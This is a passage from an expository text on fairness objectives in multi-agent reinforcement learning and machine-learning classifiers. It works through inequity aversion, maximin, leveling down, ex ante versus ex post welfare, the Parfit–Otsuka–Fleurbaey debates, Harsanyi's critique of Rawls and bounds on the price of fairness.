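A designer can also put the penalty into each agent's own reward instead of the group's score. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted a model from behavioural economics in which people dislike having less than others and also dislike having more. For agent $i$ in a group of $N$, the adjusted reward is

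$$U_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1} \sum_{j \ne i} \max(r_j - r_i, 0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1} \sum_{j \ne i} \max(r_i - r_j, 0)$$

The first and second penalties are crude models of envy and guilt, respectively. Hughes and colleagues tried a range of weights and got their strongest results with $\alpha = 5$ for envy and $\beta = 0.05$ for guilt. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) still includes the formula in its review of earlier work on fairness.

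In their experiments, Hughes and colleagues applied the penalties to a running total of recent rewards, because agents seldom collect rewards at the same moment. The arithmetic is easier with whole returns. In A, the faulty agent has 1 and the nine others are each 9 ahead, so its adjusted score is

$$1 - \tfrac{5}{9}(9 \times 9) = -44$$

In D, no agent has a higher return than the faulty agent, so it has no envy penalty and its adjusted score is 0.9. Its return has fallen by 0.1, but its adjusted score has risen by 44.9. If it could disable the other nine machines, this reward would train it to do so, even if that somewhat lowered its return.

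That is an unwelcome side effect of envy, which Hughes and colleagues wanted for another purpose. Agents in their games can fine one another, and envy gives them a reason to fine free-riders, who get ahead by leaving the shared work to others. Giving something up to bring down a free-rider is useful, but doing the same to an agent that is ahead only because it isn't broken is leveling down.

The capable agents would prefer A, where each has an adjusted score of 9.95, to D, where each has 0.9. The sum of all ten adjusted scores is also higher in A, at 45.55 compared with 9 in D. But if one agent instead has 10 and nine have 1, the adjusted scores add up to −26.45. Giving everyone 0.9 still yields a sum of 9, so, as in Kagan's case, summing the adjusted scores favors an outcome that is worse for every agent.

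The table gives the scores for the four original outcomes, calculated from the example's returns using the formulas, not measured in experiments.

| Score | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum return | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Mean minus 1.2 times the variance | 0.35 | 1.82 | 1.79 | 0.9 |
| Faulty agent's adjusted score (envy 5, guilt 0.05) | −44 | −3.4 | −4 | 0.9 |
| Each capable agent's adjusted score | 9.95 | 1.995 | 1.994 | 0.9 |

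### The fair-efficient reward

*Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems* proposes a reward that is supposed to encourage equality and efficiency together. Write $u_i$ for agent $i$'s average reward per time step so far and $\bar{u}$ for the mean of these averages across the group. Agent $i$ then receives

$$\hat{r}_i = \frac{\bar{u}/c}{\epsilon + |u_i/\bar{u} - 1|}$$

The constant $c$ is the largest reward an agent can get in one step, so the numerator measures how well the group as a whole is doing. The denominator grows as agent $i$ moves away from the mean in either direction. The paper describes $\epsilon$ as a small number that prevents division by zero and sets it to 0.1 in its experiments.

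Take two agents with average rewards of 1.0 and 0.4, and let $c$ be 1. The mean is 0.7 and each agent is 0.3 away from it, so both receive $0.7 / (0.1 + 0.43)$, or about 1.32. If both averages fall to 0.2, neither agent deviates from the mean and both receive $0.2 / 0.1 = 2.0$. Each agent has lost at least half of what it had, and the fair-efficient reward has gone up for both. (These numbers, too, are worked from the formula and do not appear in the paper.)

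Any equal level above about 0.13 scores higher than the unequal pair 1.0 and 0.4. If $\epsilon$ were 0.01, any equal level above about 0.016 would. So $\epsilon$, which is included to prevent division by zero, also determines how much every agent can lose for the sake of equality.

The paper nevertheless includes a proof that the best policies under this reward are Pareto-efficient. The proof is about agents that share a limited resource, such as processor time. Suppose some of the resource goes unused. Because the task continues forever, the agents can divide time on the resource in any proportion, so they could share out the unused part in proportion to what each already has. This would keep all the ratios $u_i/\bar{u}$ the same and raise the mean, so every agent's fair-efficient reward would rise. The best policies must therefore use the whole resource. The last step of the proof is that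 once the resource is fully used, no agent can gain unless another loses.

If reward can be divided freely, the proof holds for the two agents. They could split the same total into 0.7 each and both receive 7.0, so they would not choose 0.2 each. But the proof assumes that reward can be moved from one agent to another without losing any. It does not apply if the second agent is a damaged robot that can never average more than 0.4, however much processor time it gets. The fair-efficient reward is then highest when both agents average 0.4, where each receives 4.0. Compared with 1.0 and 0.4, the working robot loses 0.6 and the damaged one gains nothing. If the only alternatives are 1.0 and 0.4 or 0.2 each, perhaps because the robots must both use one of two fixed routes, the fair-efficient reward is higher for 0.2 each, which is worse for both robots.

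How agents behave when trained on these rewards is a separate matter, since they may never find the outcomes that the formula ranks highest.

### Leveling down in classifiers

Parfit's objection entered machine learning through programs that classify people, for example to decide who gets a loan or a medical scan. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argued that the field had become strictly egalitarian by default. Most of its fairness measures compare groups with each other and ignore how well any group does in absolute terms.

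Their main illustration is an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer. It has lower recall for Black patients than for white patients, so it misses a larger share of the Black patients who will develop cancer. Engineers can first reclassify some Black patients from low to high risk, choosing the cases where the system is least confident. This catches more cancers but causes more false alarms, which is usually worthwhile. At some point, further changes of this kind would cause too many false alarms, but part of the gap remains. The engineers can still close it by reclassifying some white patients from high to low risk. This leaves more white patients without follow-up care and makes no Black patient better off.

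Mittelstadt and colleagues trace the problem to how engineers choose between models. A rule that requires equal recall does not set a level, so 90% for both groups satisfies it and so does 40%. Engineers then pick the most accurate model that satisfies the rule. Changing the system's least confident predictions reduces accuracy very little, and both groups have some of those. Lowering the better-served group's recall while raising the other group's therefore loses less accuracy than bringing the worse-served group all the way up, which would mean overriding more confident predictions.

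They also ran standard examples from two popular toolkits, Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. With Fairlearn, they enforced three different fairness measures on a census dataset, after making the models complex enough to treat the groups differently. Each one improved results for the worse-served group and worsened them for the better-served group. An AI Fairness 360 example showed the same pattern.

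These tests are weaker evidence of leveling down than they may appear, because one group gained. Mittelstadt and colleagues count a loss as leveling down when it does nothing to help the other group, and they acknowledge that the toolkit results alone cannot establish this. Researchers often report only the gap between groups, so readers cannot tell who gained or lost. Mittelstadt and colleagues also cite stronger evidence from a 2022 computer vision study by Dominik Zietlow and colleagues. Most of the fairness methods in that study narrowed the gap in recall by lowering average recall for every group, much like a move from A to D.

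As a remedy, Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum rate. A designer requires every group's recall to reach a certain level, rather than to be equal, and then looks for the most accurate model that complies. For the ten agents, a minimum return of 1 rules out D and lets the designer choose A for its higher sum. A minimum of 1.1 leaves only B, and no option meets a minimum of 1.2. The designer therefore needs to know what the worst-off agent can achieve.

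Switching from equality to maximin does not rule out leveling down if the designer still tests for equality. Hertweck and colleagues consider systems that aim to help the worst-off individuals but also have to treat social groups fairly. One possible test is whether the worst-off 5% of each group do equally well. They point out that a system could pass this test by making the worst-off people in every group worse off, which maximin is supposed to prevent.

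### Evidence from advertising, and a repair

Later work has found the same risk outside the laboratory. A discrimination settlement required Meta to reduce differences in which groups saw certain adverts. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) tested the resulting system with real adverts for opportunities. The system reduced the differences that the settlement measured, but it also raised advertisers' costs, so the adverts reached fewer people. The settlement's targets don't cover the total number of views, so Meta could in principle meet them by showing the adverts to fewer people in every group. The evaluation cites simulations in which fairness rules for adverts carried this risk unless an extra constraint kept total views from falling.

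*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) derives the best decisions under various fairness constraints and identifies cases in which constraints meant to increase fairness left some subgroups significantly worse off. Together with the Meta results, these cases make it hard to attribute leveling down to badly chosen numbers alone. Designers should expect it when a target depends only on differences and helping the worse-off is difficult.

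*Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) avoids this problem by searching only Pareto-efficient models. Its method trains a model on a weighted sum of the groups' losses and adjusts the weights to minimize a chosen measure of unfairness. Because of the Pareto restriction, it cannot reduce inequality by harming one group for nobody's benefit. Applying the same restriction to the ten agents would exclude C and D, and the method would then choose B over A if the measure of unfairness is variance.

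## Does it matter whether the minimum is taken per step, per episode or in expectation?

So far, every return has been guaranteed. When returns depend on chance, "the lowest return" can mean the lowest reward at one step, the lowest return in one episode or the lowest expected return. On one common reading, maximin can rank one policy above another even though it gives every agent a lower expected return. This does not contradict the proof that maximin satisfies weak Pareto, because the proof covers a single list of numbers and the designer still has to choose which of these quantities to list.

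### One prize and two agents

Suppose each episode contains one prize worth 10, which two agents cannot divide. If they toss a coin for it, each has an expected return of 5, but the loser gets 0. Alternatively, they can leave the prize alone and each collect 1 for certain.

A designer can find the lowest return in each episode and average those minimums over many episodes, or average each agent's returns first and then take the lowest average:

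$$\text{average of the minimum} = \mathbb{E}\big[\min_i R_i\big] \qquad\quad \text{minimum of the averages} = \min_i \mathbb{E}[R_i]$$

The coin toss scores 0 on the average of the minimum and 5 on the minimum of the averages. The certain return of 1 each scores 1 on both. Training on the average of the minimum therefore pushes the agents away from the coin toss, although this cuts each agent's expected return from 5 to 1. Even a certain return of 0.01 each would score higher than the toss on the average of the minimum.

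Strictly speaking, this is not leveling down. In expected returns, both agents lose, but they were already equal at 5, so no inequality disappears. In a single episode, the inequality does disappear, but the agent that would have lost the toss gains 1. The complaint is that the objective violates weak Pareto applied to expected returns.

The average of each episode's lowest return can never exceed the lowest average return of any agent. In any episode, the lowest return is no higher than a given agent's return, so over many episodes its average is no higher than that agent's average. Fan and colleagues note that the same inequality holds for every concave welfare function, meaning one that never scores a blend of two outcomes below the average of their separate scores. The two versions of maximin give the same value if the same agent comes last in every episode, as a permanently faulty machine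 might, but different values if bad luck puts different agents last in different episodes.

The gap can grow quickly with the size of the group. Suppose ten agents each toss their own coin for a return of 10 or 0. Each has an expected return of 5, but all ten win in only one episode out of 1,024, so the average minimum is about 0.01. If one coin decides for all ten, they win or lose together and the average minimum is 5. Maximising the average minimum can therefore favour risks that affect every agent at once over risks that affect them separately.

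The length of an episode matters too. Suppose one episode contains two coin tosses, each for a prize. Half the time each agent wins one prize and the minimum is 10. Otherwise one agent wins both and the minimum is 0. The average minimum is 5, compared with 2 if each agent takes a guaranteed 1 both times. The tosses now score higher, even though the designer changed only where episodes begin and end.

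### Taking turns

A designer could also take the minimum at every time step and add up the results. This suits standard reinforcement learning algorithms, which use a reward at each step. But suppose only one of two agents can hold a resource at a time, and the holder receives a reward of 1 per step. The other agent gets 0, so the minimum at every step is 0. Over ten steps, the total is 0 whether one agent keeps the resource, for returns of 10 and 0, or the agents alternate, for returns of 5 each.

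If both agents abandon the resource and each collect 0.1 per step from something else, the per-step minimums add up to 1. The objective then ranks returns of 1 each above returns of 5 each. No chance is involved, so this is a plain violation of weak Pareto.

The game of film and ballet shows a milder version of the problem. The lower payoff in each round is 1, whoever chooses first. Over ten rounds, the per-step minimums therefore add up to 10 whether or not the players take turns, even though taking turns raises the minimum return for the whole episode.

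A system often has to remember who is behind to share rewards well over an episode. Fan and colleagues give an example with $n$ users. One user, chosen at random, receives a reward of 1. The system then chooses one user to leave out and gives 1 to each of the others. If it remembers who received the first reward, it can leave that user out, and everyone finishes with 1. A policy that responds only to the current state has to guess, and is right with probability $1/n$. When it guesses wrongly, one user finishes with 2 and another with 0.

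The example concerns Nash welfare, but the average of the minimum has the same values, 1 with memory and $1/n$ without it. The minimum of the averages is the same for both policies if the system without memory picks at random whom to leave out, since each user still has an expected return of 1. This is a drawback of taking averages first, because the system with memory ensures that no user gets a return of 0, without lowering the group's total.

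*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* describes a method that gives a reward at every step without taking per-step minimums. It keeps a running total for each user, and the reward at each step is the change in the welfare of those totals. The paper uses generalized Gini welfare functions, but the method also works with the minimum. When two agents take turns using a resource, the totals go from 0 and 0 to 1 and 0, which leaves the minimum unchanged, and then to 1 and 1, which raises it by 1. After ten steps the rewards add up to 5, the minimum return for the episode, or to 0 if one agent keeps the resource throughout.

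### Weighting instead of a minimum

Prioritarian weighting has a similar problem if the designer applies it to the returns from each episode. One such weighting is the sum of the square roots of the returns. The coin toss gives one agent 10 and the other 0, so it scores $\sqrt{10} + \sqrt{0} \approx 3.16$. A guaranteed return of 3 for each agent scores $2\sqrt{3} \approx 3.46$ and ranks higher, though both agents then expect 3 instead of 5. The effect is weaker than with the minimum, because the guaranteed return has to exceed 2.5 to beat the toss. If the designer takes the square roots of the expected returns instead, the toss scores $2\sqrt{5} \approx 4.47$ and ranks higher than the guaranteed 3.

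Weighting does worse than the minimum in another respect. Suppose that one coin flip decides whether both agents get 10 or both get 0. Each agent expects 5, but the expected sum of square roots is 3.16, lower than the 3.46 for a certain 3 each. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, calls this kind of violation of everyone's expected interests "extreme and hard to justify", because a concern about inequality cannot explain it when both agents always get the same amount.

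His alternative is to replace each outcome with the level that would be just as good if every agent had it, and then average those levels. If outcomes are ranked by the sum of the agents' square roots, 10 for one agent and 0 for the other is as good as 2.5 each, since $2\sqrt{2.5} = \sqrt{10}$. Under maximin, this level is the minimum. The table compares the scores, calculated from the formulas.

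| Policy | Each agent's expected return | Average of the minimum | Average of summed square roots | Average equal level (square roots) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin for one prize of 10 | 5 | 0 | 3.16 | 2.5 |
| One coin gives both agents 10 or both 0 | 5 | 5 | 3.16 | 5 |
| 3 each for certain | 3 | 3 | 3.46 | 3 |
| 1 each for certain | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The average equal level respects expected returns when the agents share their luck. It still ranks 3 each for certain above the toss for a single prize. It also makes it harder to evaluate part of a group separately, because whether a gamble that affects two agents is worth taking can depend on the returns of agents it doesn't affect. Fleurbaey acknowledges this as a practical drawback.

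### What published methods average

Fan and colleagues maximize expected welfare, so they score each episode and then average the scores. They want to avoid calling a policy fair when it is unfair in every episode and evens out only over many. Their example is close to the coin toss. A random policy gives two users either 1 and 0 or 0 and 1, with equal probability, while a second policy always gives each user slightly less than 0.5. Nash welfare is 0 in every episode under the random policy, so expected welfare favours the second.

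The certain policy gives up almost no expected return in this example. But the random policy scores exactly 0, so a policy that guaranteed each agent only 0.01 would also have beaten it. The example is a good reason to accept a slightly lower expected return, but the objective it supports sets no limit on how much lower.

Expected welfare is also harder to maximize than the welfare of expected returns. Fan and colleagues prove that, on standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best expected Nash welfare, even in small deterministic environments. The proof turns the problem of dividing indivisible items into a reinforcement learning task, in which each state is an item and each action gives that item to one user. By contrast, an algorithm can efficiently find the best randomized policy for the Nash welfare of expected returns.

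*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, published in August 2026, adopts the welfare of expected returns over expected welfare, arguing that averaging welfare scores cannot guarantee fairness because the welfare function is not linear. Its evaluation accordingly averages returns over 100 episodes before applying the welfare function. But the step-by-step reward described above adds up to the welfare of a single episode, so training on it maximizes expected welfare. The paper treats the two objectives as equivalent, which is true when returns do not vary between episodes, but not in general.

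The two measures can rank the same options differently under a generalized Gini function with weights of 2/3 on the lower return and 1/3 on the higher one. A fair coin toss that gives one agent 10 and the other 0 has an expected welfare of 3.33, while a certain 4 each has a welfare of 4, so training on expected welfare would favour the certain returns. If welfare is calculated from each agent's expected return instead, the toss scores 5 and ranks higher. A system trained on the first measure could therefore learn to choose the certain returns and score lower when evaluated on the second.

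*α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning*, from June 2026, takes a position in between. It weights each agent's expected return from a given starting state and then averages over the starting states. In the limit where only the worst-off agent counts, the objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{s_0}\Big[\min_i V_i(s_0)\Big]$$

where $V_i(s_0)$ is agent $i$'s expected return when the episode starts in state $s_0$. If the agents toss a coin after the episode starts, each has an expected return of 5 and the objective scores 5. If instead the prize starts next to one agent or the other with equal probability, and only the nearer agent can reach it, the expected returns are 10 and 0 from one start and 0 and 10 from the other. The objective then scores 0. Each agent still wins half the prizes, so the score depends on whether chance intervenes before or after the first step.

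### Must a group accept what is better in prospect for everyone?

The disagreement between these methods has a counterpart in philosophy. The ex ante Pareto principle requires us to choose an option if, before we know how chance will turn out, it gives every person a higher expected level of well-being than any alternative. The minimum of the averages respects this principle, unlike the average of the minimum.

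Fleurbaey uses a theorem by Harsanyi to explain the trade-off. If a group's score is an expected value and respects each person's expected well-being, it must be a weighted sum of the individual levels. Someone who wants to favour the worse-off, whoever they turn out to be, therefore has to give up one of those two conditions.

*Why it matters that some are worse off than others* (Otsuka and Voorhoeve, 2009) uses cases of uncertainty to argue against Parfit's Priority View. Suppose Tom is equally likely to be very badly off, at level 10, or very well off, at level 80. One treatment would raise him from 10 to 20 if he is badly off, and another from 80 to 91 if he is well off. We have to choose one before we know which he is, and we cannot ask him. The treatment for the better case has the larger expected benefit, 5.5 compared with 5, but the Priority View favours the treatment for the worse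 case because it gives more weight to gains at lower levels.

Otsuka and Voorhoeve think it is reasonable to choose the larger expected benefit for Tom, leaving aside how other people are faring. He bears the risk of missing out, but he also has the chance of gaining. If the person at 10 and the person at 80 are different people, the one at 10 has no such chance, and we should help that person first. The Priority View gives benefits the same weights in both cases, so Otsuka and Voorhoeve object that it ignores the separateness of persons, the fact that a benefit to one person does not compensate another for a loss.

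Summed square roots are open to this objection even when there is only one agent. A fair coin toss between 10 and 0 has a higher expected return than a certain 3, but it scores 1.58 and the certain 3 scores 1.73, even though there is no other agent to be fair to. Both versions of maximin avoid the problem because, with one agent, they reduce to that agent's expected return.

Parfit replied in 2012 by adding a second person, Ted. There is an equal chance that Tom is at 10 and Ted at 80, or the reverse. We can raise whoever is at 10 to 20, or whoever is at 80 to 91. Helping the better-off person gives each of them an expected level of 50.5, and helping the worse-off person gives each of them 50. Parfit argues that we should still help the worse-off person, even though this is worse in prospect for both, because we know that somebody is at 10 and not knowing who it is makes no moral difference.

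Otsuka accepts that verdict about Tom and Ted, so Parfit questions whether his view is consistent. From Tom's point of view, the choice is the same whether or not Ted is involved. If Tom can justifiably complain when we gamble on the better case and he turns out to be badly off, it is hard to see why he couldn't also complain if Ted were absent.

Parfit also tries to explain why gambling with one person's life can be easier to justify than gambling with two. Jack can live to 70 for certain, or take an even chance of living to 90 or 60, for a life expectancy of 75. In another case, Jack and Jill can both live to 70, or there can be a gamble with two equally likely outcomes: Jack lives to 60 and Jill to 70, or Jack lives to 70 and Jill to 90. The possible gain and loss are the same as before, but Jack's life expectancy falls to 65 while Jill's rises to 80. Parfit proposes that benefits count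 for more when the recipient's expected level is low, as well as when the actual level is low. This gives a reason against the two-person gamble that does not apply to the gamble with Jack alone.

With this reply, Parfit concedes that prospects matter as well as outcomes. *In Defence of the Priority View* (2012) concedes less, arguing that giving priority to the worse-off is a plausible response to the separateness of persons, and that overlooking the unity of one person's life would not straightforwardly count against a view about distributive justice.

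*Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve, 2012) makes the most direct case for judging final outcomes. In its example, two children will go blind unless a stranger treats them. One medicine would leave both with a considerable impairment (a well-being of 0.8). A second medicine would give one child perfect sight (1) and leave the other with a severe impairment (0.65), with each child equally likely to get the better result. The riskier medicine gives both children a higher expected well-being (0.825).

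The argument assumes that Teresa would rightly choose 0.8 for both children if she knew that the risky medicine would leave Bill at 0.65, and likewise if she knew that it would leave Adam there. It must leave one of them there, so she already knows what she would choose with full information, and Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that she should choose it now. Their argument does not apply when there is only one person, or when everyone shares the same luck, because full information would then sometimes favour the gamble.

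The same reasoning applies to the two agents and the prize. If a designer would choose 1 each over 10 for one agent and 0 for the other, whichever agent wins, then the designer should also choose 1 each over the coin toss. Maximin makes that choice between known outcomes, and averaging the minimum only extends it to cases of chance. Someone who finds the result absurd can reject either the argument from full information or the original choice of 1 each over 10 and 0. Neither Parfit nor Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve defend a trade that extreme. Their examples lower expected levels by 0.5 out of 50.5 and by 0.025 out of 0.825, and Teresa does not put every tiny gain for the worst-off child ahead of any gain in total well-being.

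Judging outcomes alone can also miss whether the procedure was fair. Fleurbaey discusses an example from the economist Peter Diamond, in which we can give a prize to Ann outright or toss a coin between Ann and Bob. Somebody ends up with nothing either way, so the expected minimum is 0 for both options, but most people think the toss is fairer. Parfit agrees in a similar case, where we can save only one of two people and have time to toss a coin. An objective based on outcomes alone can reflect this difference only if the returns include the value of having had a fair chance.

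Judging only prospects creates a different problem. Fleurbaey imagines a change in climate that will either help people at high latitudes and hurt those at low latitudes, or do the opposite. Either outcome is a much worse distribution than no change. But if nobody's expected well-being falls, a rule based only on prospects rates the change as harmless, even though it would rate either outcome as a catastrophe.

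Critics also say such rules are inconsistent over time. After Ann wins the toss, her prospects are better than Bob's, and another toss would make them equal again. The economists Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal answer that we should compute expected levels at one relevant moment and let later decisions depend on what has already happened. An algorithm that evaluates expected returns only from the start of an episode does this, but one that recalculates them halfway through could keep tossing the coin.

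*Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that the principle is not completely defined. The difficulty is that an agent's prospects can depend on how we describe the agent. The coin toss gives each named agent an expected return of 5, but gives "whichever agent loses the toss" an expected return of 0.

A natural compromise is to count both outcomes and prospects. In *Priority or Equality for Possible People?*, Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey defend combining final and expected well-being for choices that affect which people will exist. Fleurbaey had earlier rejected mixing the two kinds of rule, arguing that it combines the drawbacks of both. An equal mixture of the two versions of maximin gives the coin toss a score of 2.5, so it ranks the toss above a certain 1 each. But it still ranks a certain 3 each above the toss, even though both agents expect more from the toss.

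When a system serves the same people over many episodes, the two sides mostly agree. Someone who tosses a coin for a prize every day for a year will almost certainly win about half the prizes, so the minimum of the averages is close to the worst-off person's final outcome. The dispute matters most when each person gets only one episode, for example when a system allocates emergency care by coin toss and the person who loses gets no second chance.

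## Can one incapable agent cost the whole group?

Under maximin, a group can lose nearly everything it has because of one faulty agent, and it loses the most when it can help that agent only slightly. If no policy can help the agent at all, maximin no longer requires the others to give anything up, though it still permits them to. Neither case involves chance, so every return below is again guaranteed.

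### When nothing can help the faulty agent

Suppose the faulty agent has a burnt-out motor and gets a return of 1 under every policy. It is then a stuck agent, and the maximin score of any policy is

$$\min(1,\ \text{lowest return among the other nine})$$

Every policy that leaves the other nine at 1 or above scores 1. A and C tie, as before, and so would an outcome in which one of the nine had 10 and the other eight had 1. Maximin still gives a lower score to any policy that pushes a capable agent below 1. But if the stuck agent's return is 0 and no return can be negative, all policies tie.

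If the group contains only the nine capable agents, maximin ranks a return of 10 for each above a return of 2 for each. It stops doing so when the tenth agent joins, even though no decision affects that agent's return. A ranking that ignores agents with the same return in both outcomes, such as leximin, still places 10 each above 2 each.

Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance* that maximizing the minimum in reinforcement learning often produces policies that are inefficient for some users. This can happen when just one agent cannot improve.

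### When the group can help it a little

Maximin scores A at 1 and B at 1.1, so it requires moving to B, where each of the nine capable agents drops from 10 to 2. Together, the nine lose 720 units for each unit that the faulty agent gains.

B would still score higher if the capable agents had more to lose. A's score would be 1 even if they had 1,000 each in A, or if there were nine million of them, because the score depends only on the lowest return. B scores higher than A as long as every agent in B has more than 1, so the capable agents' losses affect the ranking only if they leave one of those agents with 1 or less.

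B may not be the end of it, either. Suppose each capable agent can give up any amount $x$, and the faulty agent then gains $kx$, where $k$ measures how well it responds to help. As long as the faulty agent is still the lowest, a larger $x$ raises the maximin score. The best policy is therefore the one at which all ten returns meet:

$$10 - x = 1 + kx, \quad \text{so} \quad x = \frac{9}{1+k}$$

The move from A to B corresponds to a $k$ of 0.0125, since each capable agent gives up 8 and the faulty one gains 0.1. If further help is equally effective, maximin favors taking even more from the capable agents than B does.

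| $k$ | Loss for each capable agent | Return of every agent | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 55 |
| 0.1 | 8.18 | 1.82 | 18.2 |
| 0.0125 | 8.89 | 1.11 | 11.1 |
| 0.001 | 8.99 | 1.01 | 10.1 |
| 0 (stuck) | Anything from 0 to 9 | 1 for the faulty agent, 1 to 10 for the others | 10 to 91 |

Under maximin, the less the faulty agent responds to help, the more the others have to give up, but when $k$ reaches zero they no longer have to give up anything. A designer would need very precise measurements to tell a $k$ of 0.001 from a $k$ of 0, yet the difference decides whether maximin permits A or requires nine machines to give up 90% of their returns. Maximising the sum favours helping the faulty agent only if $k$ is above 9, so that its gain exceeds the nine losses combined.

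Michailidis and colleagues propose a method that leaves this choice to the designer. It sorts the returns in each outcome from lowest to highest and compares their running totals (the lowest return, the sum of the lowest two, and so on). It discards an outcome if another outcome's totals are all at least as high and at least one is higher. The totals for A begin 1, 11, 21 and those for C begin 1, 3, 5, so the method discards C, and it discards D for the same reason. The totals for B begin 1.1, 3.1, so the first is higher than A's but the second is lower, and the method would keep both A and B.

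### Costly treatment and scarce antibiotics

Economists made this complaint about Rawls's theory soon after his book appeared in 1971. In *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, Arrow (1973) imagined a medical procedure that keeps people barely alive, with little satisfaction, and costs so much that it reduces the rest of the population to poverty. Maximin would apparently require society to adopt it.

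Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, gave three cases. In the first, a doctor has enough antibiotic for one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. Harsanyi says Rawls's principle requires the doctor to treat the cancer patient, who is less fortunate.

Whether that is right depends on what the returns measure. If they measure how much longer each patient lives, the untreated patient has a return of about zero whichever one the doctor treats, so maximin ranks the two choices equally. Leximin breaks the tie in favour of the healthy patient, who has more to gain. Harsanyi's verdict follows only if the returns measure something else, such as how well each patient's whole life has gone, and the cancer patient comes out lower on that measure.

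His second case works better. A society of two people has an indivisible surplus after meeting everyone's material needs. It can pay for advanced mathematics lessons for one person, who has exceptional talent and a passion for the subject, or for remedial training for the other, who has a severe intellectual disability and might learn to tie their shoelaces and get some minor satisfaction from it. The second person is worse off either way, so maximin requires the training. In the third case, a very expensive treatment would slightly improve one disabled person's condition, but society could afford it only by denying some of its most brilliant members a higher education. As in the trade of A for B, maximin requires the treatment no matter how many people lose their education or how much they wanted it.

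According to Harsanyi, Rawls knew that his principle had implications of this kind and thought them morally desirable. Rawls's argument, which is about people and not delivery robots, is that these implications follow from Kant's principle that we should treat people as ends and never merely as means. On this view, if we pass over someone with a disability because the same resources would produce more satisfaction elsewhere, we treat that person as a means. Harsanyi replies that using someone as a means involves using their body, their abilities or perhaps their property, and that a person who doesn't receive a resource they had no prior claim to has not been used. He adds that if this did count as using someone, sacrificing one person's great need to another's trivial one would be an even clearer case.

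### Can a designer use Rawls's reply?

Rawls responded to the examples in 1974, writing that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle" and is not meant to settle how a doctor treats patients or a university treats students. He had proposed it for a society's basic institutions. In 1983, Shenoy and Martin stated the principle in terms of representative members of economic classes. In that version, the worst-off person is a typical member of the poorest class, who may be much better off than the unluckiest individual in the country.

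Harsanyi thought this was a very poor defence because his examples don't depend on scale. The doctor with two patients can be replaced by a country deciding whether to direct its medical resources to the patients who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly sick, a choice that affects hundreds of thousands of people. He also asked whether the basic principles of morality were supposed to change above a certain number of people, and what could determine that number.

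A training objective resembles an institution in that the designer chooses it in advance and it then governs many decisions. But Rawls could leave the small decisions to other principles. In a just society, for example, doctors follow their own rules about who gets the antibiotic. Training has no such division of labour, because the algorithm adjusts what the agents do in every situation to raise the score. The agents therefore learn whatever the objective implies about small allocations, unless the designer adds something else to the objective.

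The part of the reply about representative groups is easier to apply to AI agents. Suppose five of the ten robots, including the faulty one, are an older model. In A, the older robots average 8.2 and the newer ones 10. In B, the averages are 1.82 and 2. If the designer applies maximin to these averages, it selects A, because A's lower average is 8.2 and B's is 1.82.

This protects the group only against isolated faults. If all five older robots have the same defect, and each goes from 1 in A to 1.1 in B, the lower average also goes from 1 to 1.1 and maximin again requires B. Harsanyi's enlarged examples have this form. Within each group, averaging has the same weakness as the sum, since a village can have a respectable average even if one household gets no deliveries.

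### How much of the total can a group lose?

In *The Price of Fairness*, Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011) define the price of fairness as the share of the highest possible total return that a group loses by choosing a fair outcome. They find the largest possible loss under each of two rules: max-min fairness, which is maximin with ties broken as in leximin, and proportional fairness, which maximizes Nash welfare (the product of the returns).

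$$\text{max-min: } 1 - \frac{4n}{(n+1)^2} \qquad\quad \text{proportional: } 1 - \frac{2\sqrt{n}-1}{n}$$

| Number of agents $n$ | Largest loss, max-min | Upper limit on loss, proportional |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.1% | 8.6% |
| 10 | 66.9% | 46.8% |
| 100 | 96.1% | 81.0% |

These limits rest on the assumptions that returns cannot be negative and that the group can reach any mixture of two outcomes, for example by dividing its time between them. Every agent must also have the same maximum, meaning the highest return it could get if the group did everything possible for it.

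The max-min limit follows from a short argument. Scale the returns so that each agent's maximum is 1. Let $T$ be the highest possible sum, and let $p_i$ be agent $i$'s return in the outcome that achieves it. Now let the group spend a fraction $t$ of its time on that outcome and, for each agent, a further fraction $t(1-p_i)$ on whatever is best for that agent. Every agent then gets at least

$$t\,p_i + t(1-p_i) = t$$

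The fractions add up to $t(n+1-T)$, which must equal 1, so $t = 1/(n+1-T)$. Maximin gives the worst-off agent at least $t$, so the sum under maximin is at least $nt = n/(n+1-T)$. As a share of $T$, this bound is smallest when $T = (n+1)/2$, where it equals $4n/(n+1)^2$.

With ten agents, the loss can come very close to the limit. Suppose they share 10 hours of computing time. Five of them need 2 hours each to reach a return of 1, the other five need 10 hours each, and with less time an agent's return falls proportionally. Giving all the time to the first five produces the maximum sum, 5. Maximin gives every agent a return of one sixth, so the sum is 1.67, a loss of 66.7%, and more than 8 of the 10 hours go to the five agents who need the most. Proportional fairness gives each agent one hour, so the first five get 0.5 each and the others 0.1 each, for a sum of 3 and a loss of 40%.

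According to *Tight bounds for the price of fairness* (2025), the max-min limit is exact for any number of agents, but the proportional limit has been known to be exact only when that number is a perfect square, such as 9 or 16. For ten agents, the proportional limit is still nearly exact. If three agents need 3⅓ hours each and seven need 10, the loss under proportional fairness is 46.7%, 0.1 percentage points below the limit.

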